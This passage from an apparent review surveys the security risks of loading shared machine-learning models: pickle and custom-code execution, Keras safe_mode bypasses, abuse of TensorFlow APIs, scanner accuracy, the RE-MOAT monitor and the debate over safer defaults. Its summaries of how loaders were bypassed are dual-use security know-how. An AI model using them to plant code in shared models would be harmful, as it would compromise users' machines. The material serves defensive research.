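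The researchers call the results only indicative because the sample is small. A comfort rating also doesn't show what someone would do at work under a deadline.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 612 public discussions, mostly GitHub issues and proposed code changes, about two settings that let a model's repository run its own Python files. These are `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries and `trust_repo` in PyTorch Hub, PyTorch's built-in tool for fetching models from GitHub. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. People who post about a setting are often having trouble with it, so the discussions don't show how common these misunderstandings are.

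Some developers who know about the danger still fail to prevent it. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), Huang and colleagues studied projects that had written their own restricted pickle loaders and found that 25% had insecure ones.

### Loaders advertised as safe

The documentation may also mislead users who read it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* examines two loaders that are presented as secure while restoring a complete model: Keras with `safe_mode` on, and Skops, which loads models from the scikit-learn library. The researchers studied the source code and found three previously unknown flaws in each loader, all of which allowed a malicious file to run arbitrary code.

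Both libraries describe models in JSON, a text format for data, which can make their files look harmless. But the loader turns the description into Python objects, so its safety depends on how strictly it checks what a file may ask for. Keras failed in three ways:

- A model file could name ordinary Python functions as if they were layers of the network. Keras 3.9 limited files to a set of trusted modules.
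- A file could then get around that limit by reusing Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off.
- Keras ignored `safe_mode=True`, without any warning, when the file was in its older HDF5 format.

The maintainers of Skops fixed all three of its flaws. Google's security team accepted the first two Keras reports, but later closed the HDF5 report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told the researchers that it no longer considered `safe_mode` a security boundary. "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection", the team wrote. It referred the researchers to the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. Google, acting as a CVE numbering authority, then assigned the flaw a CVE.

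HiddenLayer (2024) had received a similar answer about TensorFlow Probability, a companion library for statistical models. In June 2024, it reported to Google that loading a model could run code hidden in the file. Google replied three days later that the risk did not meet its threshold for escalation and that HiddenLayer was free to publish.

### Telling a trusted model from an untrusted one

Users who judge a model by its publisher may still load risky formats, because well-known publishers use them too. *DITTO* covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained files that use pickle, and the publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Many users would reasonably trust those companies, which would make an attack more effective if someone took over a company's account and replaced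 the file.

Other models come with their own Python code. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). These include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose users may have to run the repository's code on their machines. Most users probably won't read the code, even when a publisher follows PyTorch's advice to distribute it separately from the weights. The researchers consider manual review impractical for a site that receives thousands of new models a day.

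Scanners could help, but their warnings are often wrong. Hugging Face had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files in *DITTO*'s sample: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who accepted only files labelled "safe" would reject about a third of these. *DITTO* reports that all 21 "unsafe" files were benign. PickleScan, one of Hugging Face's scanners, also raised false alarms on 177 of 706 benign files. Users who see this many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the warnings.

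Scanners can also miss attacks. *My model is malware to you* reports 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 with abilities, such as file access and network messaging, that an attacker could use without exploiting any bug. The researchers used language models to help classify the functions by what they can do. They call these functions "persistent", which presumably means that they remain in a saved model. They built four complete attacks with 20 of the functions, which leaked a file, exposed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker a shell on the machine.

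None of the checks the researchers tried detected the attacks. This makes TensorFlow's advice about untrusted models harder to follow, because users can't tell from a file's format or a clean scan that the model is harmless. They reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, have since studied the same kind of abuse and ways to detect it.

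### Running a model in a sandbox

Both policies recommend a sandbox for untrusted models, but neither the survey nor the study of developer discussions reports how many people use one. The available evidence is about the obstacles to sandboxing.

One obstacle is that users have to keep the model in the sandbox for as long as they use it. The TensorFlow attacks run when the model processes an input, so a user who loads a model in a sandbox, sees nothing wrong and moves it to an ordinary machine is not protected from them. Another obstacle is PyTorch's advice to keep sensitive data from untrusted models, even inside a sandbox. A hospital that followed this advice could test a stranger's model on invented records but could not use it on its patients' data.

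Hubs do little of this work for users. The table combines descriptions from Siddiq and colleagues and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, both dating from the second half of 2025.

| Hub | Automatic checks on models | Isolation when a model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Scans for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, plus outside scanners | None for custom code |
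| PyTorch Hub | None documented | None |
| Kaggle Models, which absorbed TensorFlow Hub in 2023 | None documented | Only in Kaggle's own cloud notebooks |

PyTorch Hub repeats the warning that models are programs and asks users to confirm that they trust a repository. All 26 repositories on its list run custom code, so a user who refuses can't load anything. The confirmation helps someone who mistyped a repository's name, but it gives no information about whether the code is safe.

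Some cloud services restrict custom code, and Siddiq and colleagues found complaints from developers who could not deploy models on managed services such as Amazon's SageMaker for this reason. Developers who wanted to avoid the trust setting sometimes copied repositories and edited the files, or altered the library itself. This can be a sensible precaution if they read the code, but it leaves them with a private copy that no longer receives fixes.

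### Judging a model by its behaviour

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, the same group in Milan (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) observe that ordinary models need very little from the computer. Their tool, RE-MOAT, runs a model and monitors its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server. It reports any that aren't on a list of what benign models do in the same framework at the same stage, so it doesn't depend on recognising a bad file.

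The researchers built the list from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, before testing any malicious ones. It has only 27 distinct entries for loading and running models in PyTorch and Keras and running them in TensorFlow. They then carried out three tests:

1. RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks. These included the four TensorFlow attacks, 23 based on published CVEs, and four based on a Keras flaw that was not yet public.
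2. The researchers downloaded 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and could analyse 77,974 of them. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious.
3. On a set of 334 pickle-based models, RE-MOAT made no errors, while PyTorch's `weights_only=True` stopped every malicious file but also refused 117 of 275 benign ones (42.5%).

The comparison depends on what counts as malicious. The researchers relabelled 21 files as benign, 18 of them because they only ran a command such as printing a message. Under the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files. Most of the relabelling is reasonable, since printing a message is harmless. Digregorio and colleagues point out that `weights_only` isn't meant to load complete models, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

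The large test shows that false alarms are rare, but it can't show how many attacks the tool missed, because nobody checked the files it passed. The test also covered only loading and excluded about 12% of the files because they needed additional libraries. A malicious model might also detect the monitoring and hold back its attack, which the tool doesn't try to prevent.

On a laptop, preparation took about 0.1 to 2.3 seconds on average and monitoring added up to 3.2 seconds, depending on the framework and stage. An expert analyst needs much longer, between ten minutes and three hours to check each new kind of behaviour and one or two working days to add a framework.

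A hub could easily have the resources for this. It would be less useful to a home user, who would still need a sandbox because RE-MOAT only records a violation and lets the model continue.

### Who should bear the risk

The maintainers of TensorFlow and PyTorch argue that a framework can't police the programs it is built to run, and that they should honestly say so, as they do in their policies. Google's security team made the same argument to the Milan researchers, writing that a truly safe mode in Python "isn't really possible".

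The survey gives this position some support. With `safe_mode` on, only 8 of 53 respondents worried about arbitrary code, although the researchers had found three ways to run it. A plain warning would not have given anyone false reassurance. Filters also need constant repair, as Keras's developers learned when their first fix led to another bypass. A loader that accepts TensorFlow models can hardly be safer than those models. Digregorio and colleagues later noticed that one type of Keras layer loads a TensorFlow SavedModel, and that a malicious SavedModel could get past safe mode, a problem Keras's developers already knew about.

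The opposing view is that the warning shifts the risk to people who share models as if they were data, and that safer defaults would protect them better. The CERT Coordination Center took this view of Keras. Siddiq and colleagues want hubs to sandbox untrusted custom code by default and check uploads more strictly. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* takes a middle position. It agrees that users must treat shared models as code, but criticises frameworks and hubs for leaving users responsible, and recommends that dangerous older options require explicit permission.

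A warning works only if people read and understand it before they load a file, and nearly half of the respondents didn't mention code execution when they saw `weights_only=False`. PyTorch's new default in version 2.6 protects them whatever they believe. The main objection is that people learn to switch off defaults that refuse too many good files. *DITTO* notes that even PickleBall, a loader designed to accept more models, refused 51 of 252 benign ones in its own evaluation. Defaults also help only those who upgrade, and Keras releases from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer versions after the security fixes came out.

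On balance the evidence favours safer defaults for people who download models, with the warning as a supplement. Nearly all of the 77,974 models in the Milan test loaded without doing anything outside a very short list of actions, which weakens the frameworks' strongest argument, that models need broad powers. If ordinary models need equally little when they process inputs, a framework could offer a restricted mode for strangers' models, without access to files or the network, and keep full powers for a developer's own.

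Such a mode would create extra work for the maintainers, because a memory error in an op could let a hostile model escape the restrictions. Many of the crashes and memory errors that TensorFlow's rewritten policy excludes could then be vulnerabilities, so the maintainers would have to examine them and issue advisories when they fix the real ones.
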